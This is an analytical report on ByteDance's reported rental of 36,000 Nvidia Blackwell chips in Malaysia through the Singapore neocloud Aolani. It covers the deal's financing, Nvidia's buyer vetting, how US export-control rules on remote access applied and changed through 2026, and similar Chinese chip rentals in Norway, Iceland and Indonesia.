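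Nvidia used to check mainly whether a shipment was going somewhere restricted, according to *Nvidia Just Cut Half Its Asia AI Chip Buyers*, a blog post by the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide. A buyer registered in Singapore or Malaysia could pass even if its parent company was in China. In July 2026, Nvidia removed more than half of its approved Asian buyers and began to examine buyers' ownership, as the Financial Times reported and Reuters confirmed.

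The Journal had published its story four months earlier. If Fusion Worldwide's description is right, Nvidia could have cleared Aolani for the Malaysian cluster without looking closely at its owners. Aolani also seems to have passed the stricter test, since it announced a new agreement with Nvidia in September, two months after the cull.

By November Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026). The full Malaysian cluster would make that difficult for Aolani, which expects to have a little over 48,000 GPUs in early 2027. If ByteDance rented 36,000 of them and every chip earned the same, ByteDance would supply about three quarters of Aolani's revenue. To stay within the limit, Aolani could rent at most about 23,500 chips to Chinese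 customers. Whether Aolani complied would also depend on how Nvidia defines revenue outside China, because ByteDance could sign its contract through a subsidiary in Singapore and use the chips for customers outside China.

### How Aolani could pay for $2.5 billion of hardware

The cluster's reported cost is 25 times the $100 million of hardware that Aolani had in March 2026. That $100 million would buy about 1,400 chips at the cluster's average cost of $69,000 each, or somewhat more of the older, cheaper H100s.

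Neoclouds can make such a jump because they seldom pay for a large cluster out of their own funds. Typically, a customer first signs a contract to rent the chips for several years. The neocloud then borrows from a bank or investment fund against the promised rent, often with the chips as collateral, and buys the hardware. The customer's payments cover the loan. Lenders therefore care most about whether the customer will pay, and ByteDance is a far larger and better-known company than Aolani.

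Recovering $2.5 billion over five years would require rent of at least $500 million a year, or roughly $1.60 per hour for each of the 36,000 chips if none is ever idle. Electricity, the building, staff and interest would add to that. At a rate of 10 percent, the first year's interest would be $250 million, more than twice the value of everything Aolani was operating in March. Aolani probably could not borrow on those terms without a firm commitment from ByteDance or a guarantee from someone else.

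The lender would also bear a political risk, which the November 2026 rule has made real. If the US government stopped the rental halfway through the contract, Aolani would have to find another customer for 36,000 chips that lose value every year.

ByteDance could also pay in advance, which would reduce or eliminate Aolani's need to borrow. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, paid about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to AsiaOne, including some to Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that the US government has since blacklisted. Megaspeed's internal records list a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system. If the systems were alike, the deposit was as large as the full price of the hardware, and the customer in effect financed machines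 it would not own.

Such a deposit would be consistent with Aolani's statement that customers do not own its chips or have any claims over them. ByteDance could claim computing time or a refund from Aolani, but not the servers. It would carry much of the financial risk, so in economic terms it would be more like a buyer than an ordinary tenant is. There is no direct evidence that ByteDance made such a deposit.

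Tom's Hardware reports "initial payments" but does not name the payer or the recipient. If ByteDance paid Aolani, the money may have been a deposit on the rental. If Aolani paid Aivres, an order for servers existed, and the money could have come from investors, lenders or ByteDance. The size of the payments is also unknown, so it is unclear how firmly anyone had committed to the full 500 systems.

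Aolani's shareholders could have put in new capital, or Aivres could have let Aolani pay over time, but the coverage of the March plan mentions no investment round, bank loan or supplier loan.

### The September 2026 agreement with Nvidia

The first public information on how Aolani finances its growth came six months later, on September 21, 2026, when it announced what it called a strategic compute collaboration with Nvidia. The 22,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs due in early 2027 would go to one site in Malaysia and one in the Philippines, bringing Aolani's total capacity to more than 100 megawatts.

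The announcement describes a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model" that will make financing available and let Aolani expand with less of its own capital. It gives no amounts or percentages and doesn't specify what each side would do. In a revenue-sharing deal, a supplier usually accepts part of the customer's future income instead of some upfront payment. Credit support usually means a stronger company promises to cover some of a weaker one's obligations, which makes lenders more willing to lend and lowers the interest rate. Nvidia is the obvious candidate for both roles, but Aolani wrote the announcement, which quotes Chia and nobody from Nvidia.

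If Nvidia does take a share of Aolani's rental income, it has a financial interest in the customers it is supposed to vet. It would earn money from selling the chips and again from their rental, which could make it less inclined to turn away a large Chinese customer. But as a company sharing the revenue, it could also demand to see who is paying, and it would lose income if Washington shut the rental down.

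The September agreement covers a later type of chip, and the announcement contains nothing about the earlier plan for the Malaysian cluster. The agreement is therefore not evidence of how Aolani meant in March to pay for that cluster.

A week later, Aolani gave details of a Philippine site in a joint announcement with YCO Cloud, the Philippine company that will provide the data center (LiveNews.co.nz, *YCO Cloud and Aolani partner*, 2026). The first phase will have more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in GB300 NVL72 racks and should open in the first quarter of 2027. Aolani will supply and operate the equipment and provide the GPU financing. The intended customers are government bodies, local companies and startups, and foreign AI companies. If this is the Philippine site in the Nvidia agreement, as the dates and chip type suggest, fewer than 12,000 of the 22,000 GPUs are left for Malaysia.

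### The October 2026 letters of intent

On October 19, 2026, Aolani announced that it had signed letters of intent to take up another 500 megawatts of data center capacity at several sites in Malaysia, with operations due to begin in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua. This would raise its planned capacity in the country from about 80 megawatts, committed in 2026, to as much as 580 megawatts. Aolani would install and run the GPUs once the facilities were complete. The sites are to meet the Tier III standard, under which operators can repair any part of the power or cooling system without shutting down the computers.

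By Aolani's own figures, a fleet of 48,000 GPUs on 100 megawatts uses about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, so the new sites' 500 megawatts would support around 240,000. At $69,000 each, they would cost about $16.5 billion. This is only a rough estimate, because newer chips will probably use more power and have different prices. Aolani also hopes to run more chips on the same power supply. Thailand Business News' *Aolani, Karman partner to unlock 50% more AI compute capacity* (2026) announces a partnership with Karman, which makes systems for managing electricity in data centers.

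A letter of intent usually records what two parties hope to agree on and leaves either free to withdraw. This one covers space and power, so Aolani would still have to finance and obtain the chips. The announcement says the capacity will serve AI companies and global hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) but names none of them.

### Whether the Malaysian cluster was delivered

Neither Aolani's September announcements nor later coverage of Aivres reports that the 36,000 chips were delivered. The New York Times investigation connects Aivres's servers to ByteDance, but its export figures end in February 2026, before the Journal described the deployment as a plan.

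The best indirect evidence is Aolani's GPU count, a little over 26,000 excluding the chips due in early 2027. At the cluster's average cost, that many Blackwell chips would be worth about $1.8 billion, 18 times the value of the hardware Aolani reported in March. Either Aolani received a great deal of equipment between March and September, or its total includes chips it had ordered but not yet installed. The announcement's phrase "total deployment" could mean either.

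If the 26,000 chips were in place, the Malaysian cluster is the most likely explanation for many of them, because it is the only project of that size reported for Aolani before September. But the count includes the H100s Aolani already had and doesn't break down the rest by type, country or customer.

Aolani's power figures suggest a similar scale. At 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, the 80 megawatts it committed to in Malaysia in 2026 would support about 38,000 chips. Subtracting the 10,000 GPUs in the Philippines from the total of 48,000 also gives 38,000, if all the others are in Malaysia. This is close to the Journal's 36,000, and ByteDance's cluster may have been arriving in stages, with the last part due in early 2027. But the match may be a coincidence, since the chips due in 2027 are Blackwell Ultras and Aolani could be renting any of its GPUs to someone else.

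Any equipment the cluster still lacked became much harder to deliver in late 2026. On November 26 the Financial Times reported that Dell and Supermicro, two large server makers, had told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that their orders would not ship. The newspaper cited three unnamed sources, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment. Morales's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) links the halt to the new license requirement for data centers in those countries. The Philippines is not among the four, so the halt threatens Aolani's Malaysian site more directly than its Philippine one. Aolani could not easily turn to Aivres either, because Nvidia no longer plans to supply Aivres.

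## Why US rules allowed the rental in March 2026

In March 2026 a company could ship advanced chips to Malaysia without a US license unless something about the buyer or the intended use required one. Under the usual reading of the rules, Aivres could therefore deliver Blackwell servers to Aolani, and Aolani could rent them to ByteDance, without seeking BIS approval. The text of the November 2026 rule casts doubt on part of that reading, so the legality of earlier rentals is less settled than it seemed when the Journal published its story.

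### How the rules applied to each step

The EAR control items, meaning goods, software and technology. A license requirement normally arises from one of three events: an export, which sends an item out of the United States; a reexport, which sends it from one foreign country to another; or a transfer (in-country), which changes its end use or end user within the same foreign country.

Whether such an event needs a license depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and how the recipient will use it. Blackwell chips and servers that contain them are on the US list of controlled items, so whether the Malaysian cluster needed a license depended on the destination, the recipient and the use.

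The export was Aivres's shipment to Malaysia. BIS had earlier required licenses to send advanced chips to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, three lists of countries that raise security concerns. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Malaysia was on none of the lists. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS added Malaysia by name, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, only in the November 2026 rule.

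The recipient was Aolani, a Singapore company with no known Chinese parent. US rules did not prohibit the reported uses, which were commercial AI research and serving customers.

ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing, so it would have needed a license to buy the racks itself. But it was not on the Entity List, and under the plan it would only use the racks remotely. The rental's legality therefore depended on whether remote use counted as an export, reexport or transfer to ByteDance. BIS had published its view of cloud computing in 2009.

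### Why BIS did not treat computing power as an export

In 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to grid and cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines. BIS (2009) replied with an advisory opinion, a letter that interprets the rules for a particular set of facts. BIS concluded that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

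BIS also said that a cloud company was not the exporter when a foreign customer sent its computing results to another country, because the customer got the main benefit. By that reasoning, Aolani would not be the exporter if ByteDance copied a finished model from Malaysia to China. BIS added that a cloud company did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, because the cloud service was outside the rules.

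The opinion had limits. A provider still exports any controlled software, or non-public technical manuals and advice, that it sends to a customer. The EAR also restrict some services by "U.S. persons", a term that covers American citizens and companies, even when no item is transferred. An American provider needed a license if it knew that its computing would directly assist certain foreign missile programs, or chemical or biological weapons programs anywhere.

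In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its reasoning to software. It considered an online store whose customers used programs on a remote server without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, since the foreign user only sent in data and received the processed data back, but said there might still be an export of technology.

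The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes from the two opinions that, before November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the chips would have required a license.

ByteDance's plan was rather different from the service described to BIS in 2008. That service could not see what its customers were running and moved their work among many machines. ByteDance might occupy a whole cluster for years, and Aolani would know which racks it was using. BIS warned in its 2009 opinion that different facts could lead to different obligations, but its main reason, that the provider ships nothing to the user, also applies to a rental of 36,000 chips.

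A cluster's size and exclusivity matter more to another part of the opinion. Some computers had left the United States under a license exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them even remotely. BIS said that such conditions still applied when the owner used the computer to provide a cloud service. It exempted clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using, but that would be easy to tell on a cluster reserved for one customer.

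BIS already had a way to restrict remote users, by attaching conditions to the hardware's export license. It could not do this for the Malaysian cluster in March 2026 because the hardware did not need a license.

### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, in a rule that also covered the machines for making them. It wanted to keep certain foreign militaries and intelligence services from developing advanced weapons modeling and AI, as it later explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It expected them to use AI for faster military decisions, logistics, electronic warfare and the surveillance of citizens.

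These first controls depended mainly on destination, so Chinese companies could buy through subsidiaries in other countries. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which changed the performance limits and covered more countries. The rule also required a license for sales anywhere in the world to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

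After that requirement took effect on November 17, 2023, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore needed a license to buy Blackwell chips, just as its parent in Beijing did. The subsidiary could still rent the same chips in Singapore from an owner without a Chinese parent, so the rule made renting more attractive.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have changed the export requirements for Malaysia. The rule required a license to send advanced chips to any end user in any country, with exceptions for some sales. BIS would judge applications by the destination's sensitivity, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient accepted.

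One reason was that Chinese companies were still using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, according to public reporting that BIS considered credible. BIS also wanted developers to build the largest clusters only in places with a fairly low risk of diversion or misuse. A purchase of 36,000 Blackwell chips by a young company in Southeast Asia was the sort of deal BIS meant to examine. Even if BIS had approved the sale, it could have used the license to limit who rented the chips.

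The Diffusion Rule also created the first export control category for model weights, the numerical settings that training produces. It applied to the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. Earlier export controls had dealt with the chips needed to train a model.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, BIS announced that it planned to rescind the rule, and Under Secretary of Commerce Kessler told BIS staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The formal notice that was supposed to follow came 18 months later, as part of the November 2026 rule.

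In March 2026, the worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations, but BIS had said it would not enforce the requirement. Aivres therefore needed no license in practice, though an enforcement decision gives a company less certainty than a repeal. Morrison Foerster notes that the decision also left unclear which older requirements still applied.

### Confusion over sales to Chinese subsidiaries

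The Diffusion Rule had moved some older license requirements to a different part of the regulations. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies began to ask whether the 2023 requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent had lapsed too. On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" reached officials and policy experts in Washington. It alleged that Chinese companies could now get the most advanced chips without restriction, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

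The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded two days later, on a Sunday, with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that the requirement still applied, as it had since November 2023. The guidance answered industry questions about whether BIS was still enforcing it, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

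Some Trump administration officials disagreed about whether their own policy had opened a gap, Tech Times wrote, citing Bloomberg. The article says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but the May 2026 guidance came only a little over 12 months after the May 2025 decision. Some Chinese AI companies used the period to buy chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China*. One source put the total in the hundreds of thousands of chips, but a single source is not enough to establish so large a number.

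BIS allowed data centers that had received the chips without a required license to keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

This dispute over subsidiaries concerned purchases, so it would have affected ByteDance's plan only if Aolani, the buyer, turned out to have a Chinese parent. Renting was safer for ByteDance in March 2026 because it did not depend on how the dispute was resolved.

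### The May 2025 warning about training models

On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS also issued a warning to cloud companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) deals with the use of advanced chips to train AI models for companies with headquarters in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau. It lists three activities that may need a license:

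- supplying chips to a cloud company that the supplier knows will use them for such training
- changing the use or user of chips that a cloud company already has, so that they serve such training
- supporting such training as a U.S. person

The first item closely matches the Malaysian plan, with Aivres as the supplier and Aolani as the cloud company. Someone who read only the list might conclude that the whole arrangement needed a license.

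Under the narrower sentence above the list, these activities may require a license when there is "knowledge" that someone will use the AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a video generator or chatbot for a Chinese company, or a model for ByteDance's customers in Europe, would not meet that condition. The statement also concerns training and does not mention serving users, which was part of ByteDance's reported purpose.

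In *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, Morrison Foerster notes that this statement and the other documents BIS published that day were not regulations but raised expectations for how carefully companies should check their customers. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement*, Hughes Hubbard & Reed interprets the statement as a warning, especially to foreign data centers with Chinese clients.

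The May 2025 statement moved BIS somewhat from its 2009 position, which let cloud companies ignore a customer's nationality in most cases. After the statement, cloud companies had reason to ask customers headquartered in China what they were training and for whom, but still didn't need a license if the answer was an ordinary commercial one.

### The January 2026 policy on sales to China

Two months before the Journal's story, BIS relaxed its licensing policy on some chips for China. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. BIS had previously started from the position that it would refuse a license, so the change gave applicants a real chance of getting one.

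The new policy covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A Blackwell chip in an NVL72 rack does about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

- 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 TPP, nearly twice the limit

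The H200 is about 2.5 times slower than Blackwell, so its TPP is around 16,000. Blackwell also exceeds the memory bandwidth limit. The rack has 576 terabytes per second across 72 chips, or 8,000 gigabytes per second per chip. Sales of Blackwell chips to China therefore remained under the presumption of denial.

Even H200 exports to China and Macau had to meet strict conditions. The exporter had to show that American customers had enough supply and that shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half of shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before they were shipped. The buyer had to screen its remote users, and the application had to list any who were located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company was located in one of them.

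BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China, even for chips as slow as the H200. The rules in March 2026 therefore treated ByteDance's options very differently:

| Option | License required? | BIS policy on applications |
|---|---|---|
| Buy H200s for use in China | Yes | Case by case, with conditions |
| Buy Blackwell chips for use in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
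| Buy either chip through a subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, according to BIS | Presumption of denial |
| Rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia from a company without a Chinese parent | No, on the usual reading | None, because nobody had to apply |

The option with the fastest chips also received the least government scrutiny. BIS knew about remote access by then, since it asked about remote users in applications for the slower H200. But it could ask only companies that applied for a license.

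### The argument that earlier rentals did need a license

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 rule contains "a series of significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. The assertions concern data centers that had given remote access to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, which would include a cluster that Aolani had rented to ByteDance.

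In the background section of its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control on data centers "a logical extension of existing controls." It then states that a license is already required to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips "for" companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in those places.

In its May 2026 guidance, BIS had written of exports "to" such companies. The difference could matter a great deal because Aivres would ship the racks to Aolani, but BIS could say they were for ByteDance if Aolani had ordered them to fill a contract with ByteDance. BIS had used similarly broad language before, in the background to the Diffusion Rule, where it described the 2023 controls as covering certain activities "on behalf of" companies with headquarters in China.

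The advisory opinions do not fully answer this argument. They explain why Aolani exports nothing when it rents out computing power, but not whether Aivres needs a license to ship racks to Aolani when it knows that a Chinese company will have sole use of them. One could accept everything BIS wrote in 2009 and still conclude that the shipment needed a license because ByteDance was the real end user.

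BIS could make a similar argument about chips that were already in Malaysia. A transfer (in-country) includes a change of end user. If Aolani reassigned racks from a Singaporean bank to ByteDance, the end user would change, provided that a remote customer counts as an end user.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says that BIS's promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covers only transactions that do not "involve" companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. If having a known Chinese tenant counts as involving such a company, the worldwide license requirement might have applied to Aivres's shipment after all. This argument is weak because it depends on one verb in a law firm's summary, and BIS itself wrote in November 2026 that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced."

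The best evidence against the argument is BIS's May 2025 policy statement, which addressed the exact case of a supplier that ships chips to a cloud company to train models for a Chinese customer. BIS said a license might be necessary if there was knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use. That condition would have been pointless if the 2023 rule had already required a license for every such shipment.

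The November 2026 documents also support the usual reading. In the rule's summary, BIS says it is establishing "new restrictions" on supplies to data centers that provide remote computing. In the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), it describes aligning the protections for remote access with existing controls on physical shipment, which suggests that the two had differed until then.

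BIS also gave data centers that were already serving Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a license, and threatened those that did not with "future export restrictions". It did not announce penalties for their earlier service. This is only limited evidence that the earlier service was legal, because an agency can give extra time to companies it believes have broken the law. In May 2026, for example, BIS had let data centers keep using chips they should not have received without a license.

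On balance, the usual reading is stronger for ordinary commercial rentals. Two published opinions supported it, BIS had not contradicted them in a regulation, and Wiley states it without reservation. The reading is weakest for a cluster that a supplier builds and ships for one Chinese customer, as the Journal described the Malaysian plan.

The dispute could affect many more chips than ByteDance's. If BIS's broader reading were correct, it might also cover the Blackwell computers worth more than $3 billion that Aivres sent to Southeast Asia, since those ultimately served Chinese customers. The EAR forbid companies to go ahead with a transaction when they know a violation has occurred. Hughes Hubbard & Reed note that this prohibition extends to financing, so a bank that lent money against such chips could also violate it.

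### Facts that could have made the deal unlawful

Even under the usual reading of the US rules, some circumstances could have made the Malaysian plan illegal in March 2026. No public evidence establishes that any of them existed, but most of the relevant documents are private.

Aivres, Aolani or Nvidia could have needed a license if it knew, at the time of the transaction, that a model trained on the cluster was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS warned in the policy statement that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid learning inconvenient facts. A contract with a Chinese military institute would be strong evidence of knowledge. A general-purpose model is harder to judge, because ByteDance could train it for commercial use and a military customer could adopt it later.

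**Chinese control of Aolani.** If Aolani had a Chinese ultimate parent, Aivres would have needed a license for the shipment, whoever rented the chips.

The advisory opinions protect a company that provides computing capacity as a service. They would not protect a sale presented as a rental, in which ByteDance owned the racks and Aolani was the provider in name only. The clearest sign of a sale would be title papers in ByteDance's name. An agreement to hand over the racks when the lease ended, or a right for ByteDance to move them, would also raise doubts. Advance payment alone would not show a sale, since renters can also pay early.

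The 2009 opinion depends on whether the provider ships anything to the user, and it sets no limit on time or quantity, so the contract length matters little. Exclusive use would mainly strengthen the broader argument that ByteDance was the end user from the start.

ByteDance's engineers might need technical help from Aolani or its suppliers to run a large cluster well. Sharing public manuals would not require a license, but sharing controlled software or unpublished technical information could, even though the rental itself did not.

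ByteDance was not on the Entity List, but it could have passed computing power on to an organization that was. Under the 2009 reasoning, this would still not be an export of the chips, though it would be a warning sign about their real end use. A supplier that knew of the plan before shipping would have had trouble describing ByteDance as an ordinary commercial customer.

Aolani or anyone else would have needed a license to reexport the racks to China, and BIS would presumably have refused it.

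Aolani also risked being added to the Entity List even if it broke no rule, which would have cut it off from the American chips its business depends on. In the policy statement, BIS said that it could list foreign companies for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests "even where no violation of the EAR occurs." It gave the example of training models for Chinese companies that could support weapons or military-intelligence uses. This wording left BIS considerable discretion.

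## ByteDance's other rented chips, and how far Chinese AI depends on renting abroad

According to press reports, ByteDance also rents Nvidia chips from other suppliers in Norway and Iceland, and in March 2026 it was considering another cluster in Indonesia. Tencent and smaller Chinese developers have made similar deals. Estimates from 2026 suggest that chips rented abroad supply between a quarter and a half of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, but these estimates rely heavily on press reports and guesswork.

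### Why ByteDance wants computing power outside China

ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users and plays the role in China that ChatGPT plays elsewhere, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi's SemiAnalysis report *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). They also rate ByteDance's Seedance as the best video generation model. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has AI teams in Singapore and the United States, so it has both customers and engineers who could use a foreign cluster.

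ByteDance is a private company, so there is no official figure for its capital spending comparable to those of its listed rivals. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the total a year earlier, and Everlyn and colleagues call ByteDance the largest spender. If it outspent each of the three that quarter, it spent more than about $6.7 billion, because at least one of them must have spent at least a third of the total.

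China has plenty of buildings and electricity for AI, but export restrictions have made chips scarce. Its data centers have a capacity of more than 24 gigawatts, and builders there routinely finish a 100-megawatt facility in under a year. ByteDance occupies nearly 5 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of the total. The Malaysian cluster, including its cooling, would need about 90 megawatts, less than 2 percent of what ByteDance has in China. Much of ByteDance's Chinese capacity presumably runs ordinary servers for its video apps, but with that much capacity at home, the company would not need to go to Malaysia for space or power.

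ByteDance rents nearly all of its data center space in China too, but those contracts mostly cover the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. In Malaysia it would have to rent the chips as well, because it could not buy Blackwells without a US license.

Legal imports of better Nvidia chips into China were slow to start. President Trump formally approved limited H200 exports on January 13, 2026, but Chinese customs then told Nvidia that the chips could not enter the country, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia*. Later that month, Beijing indicated that companies could buy H200s but should prioritize Chinese hardware. When the Journal reported the Malaysian plan in March, US officials said Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China.

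US licenses reportedly let each customer buy at most 75,000 H200s, but no such cap applied to rentals in May 2026 (King, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, 2026). The Malaysian cluster alone would perform arithmetic about as fast as 90,000 H200s.

### Training abroad and serving at home

The Online Citizen reports that Chinese companies often train their models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and can then run them on Chinese chips at home, including Huawei's. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

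This arrangement makes technical sense because serving a model is easier to divide among slower chips than training one is. Serving at home also lets a company keep its Chinese users' conversations inside China.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented foreign chips for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection is weak for a single cluster. During training, the chips constantly exchange data with each other but exchange little with the engineers once the training data has arrived. A cluster in Malaysia would train a model about as fast for a customer in Beijing as for one in Kuala Lumpur. Latency would be a serious problem if ByteDance tried to spread one training run over Malaysia, Norway and China, so the chips it rents in different countries are not equivalent to one large training cluster.

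A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article thought China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle. These restrictions would matter most for models that learn from Chinese users' behavior, and less for early training, which relies largely on public text.

The division between training abroad and serving at home is not strict, since ByteDance reportedly wanted the Malaysian cluster for both.

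### The Indonesian plan and the Norwegian contract

In March 2026, ByteDance was considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s at a data center in Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be equivalent to about 17,500 H100s, roughly a fifth the size of the Malaysian cluster. The evidence for the Indonesian cluster is even weaker than for the Malaysian one, because ByteDance could consider a deployment without signing a contract or placing an order.

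The Norwegian deal is far better documented. Nscale, a British neocloud backed by Nvidia, filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on September 18, 2026, before a planned listing in New York. The company reported 2025 revenue of $33.0 million and warned investors that it depended on a few customers, but did not name the largest. Five days later, the Financial Times identified that customer as ByteDance, which had rented through a Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. (Dina, *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, 2026).

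Spring's name was in a supporting document, the agreement for a $105 million loan that financed 2,304 B200s at Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, Norway. The agreement lists a cloud services contract between Spring and an Nscale company. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the document describes Spring as a significant customer. Spring accounted for about $24 million, or 73 percent, of Nscale's 2025 revenue.

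The filings and the press each supply part of the evidence:

| Fact | Basis |
|---|---|
| Nscale had revenue of $33.0 million in 2025 | Prospectus |
| A few customers supply much of Nscale's revenue | Prospectus, which does not name the largest |
| The loan finances 2,304 B200s in Glomfjord | Loan agreement |
| Spring has a cloud services contract with an Nscale company | Loan agreement |
| Spring supplied 73 percent of Nscale's 2025 revenue | Press reports |
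| Spring belongs to ByteDance | Financial Times; neither filing mentions ByteDance |

Nscale's largest customer still supplied 52 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Fortune's reading of the prospectus, which Dina cites. Nscale's revenue for those six months was $140.6 million, so that customer paid about $73 million, three times what Spring paid in all of 2025. The customer may have been ByteDance again, but the prospectus does not name it for that period either.

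The loan is also a documented example of how a neocloud can finance chips for ByteDance. It comes to about $45,600 per chip, roughly two-thirds of the estimated $69,000 per chip for the Malaysian cluster. That is consistent with a lender covering most of the hardware cost and Nscale finding the rest. Aolani could have financed the Malaysian cluster the same way on a larger scale, but it has published no such agreement.

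The Glomfjord site is small for current AI training. Its 2,304 chips would take about 500 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations, compared with 32 days for the Malaysian cluster, assuming the same efficiency for both.

Tan makes a stronger claim about a nearly identical number of chips, the 2,300 Blackwells that INF Tech rents in Indonesia. Tan writes that they are enough to fine-tune a leading model but "orders of magnitude fewer" than INF Tech would need to train a new one. This is true of the largest models but not of every capable one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, which have about the same arithmetic speed as H100s. If each B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, 2,304 B200s could do that much computation in about three weeks. V3 is an old model by now, but the computation it required shows that a modest rental can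 support more than fine-tuning.

### Nscale's $3 billion of Chinese leases

On December 1, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nscale's business with Chinese companies was much larger than the Norwegian contract. Nscale had leases worth about $3 billion with ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, plans to rent about 6,000 GB300 chips at an Nscale facility in Indonesia. Nscale had also discussed a lease with Alibaba, but the report did not present that deal as final.

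ByteDance has leases in Iceland as well as Norway and already uses both sites, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* (2026). The coverage does not give the number of chips in Iceland or each customer's share of the $3 billion.

The $3 billion total comes from unnamed people, so AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) labels the story a rumor. Filings confirm the chips and the Singapore tenant in the Norwegian contract, which makes the general claim believable, but they do not confirm the total.

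In a separate deal in December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Tan, or $80,000 per chip. At that rate, Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia would cost about $480 million and ByteDance's 2,304 in Norway about $180 million, leaving more than $2 billion of the $3 billion for Iceland and the other customers. ByteDance's Icelandic lease could therefore be far larger than its Norwegian one, the other Chinese customers could be large, or Nscale may charge much more per chip.

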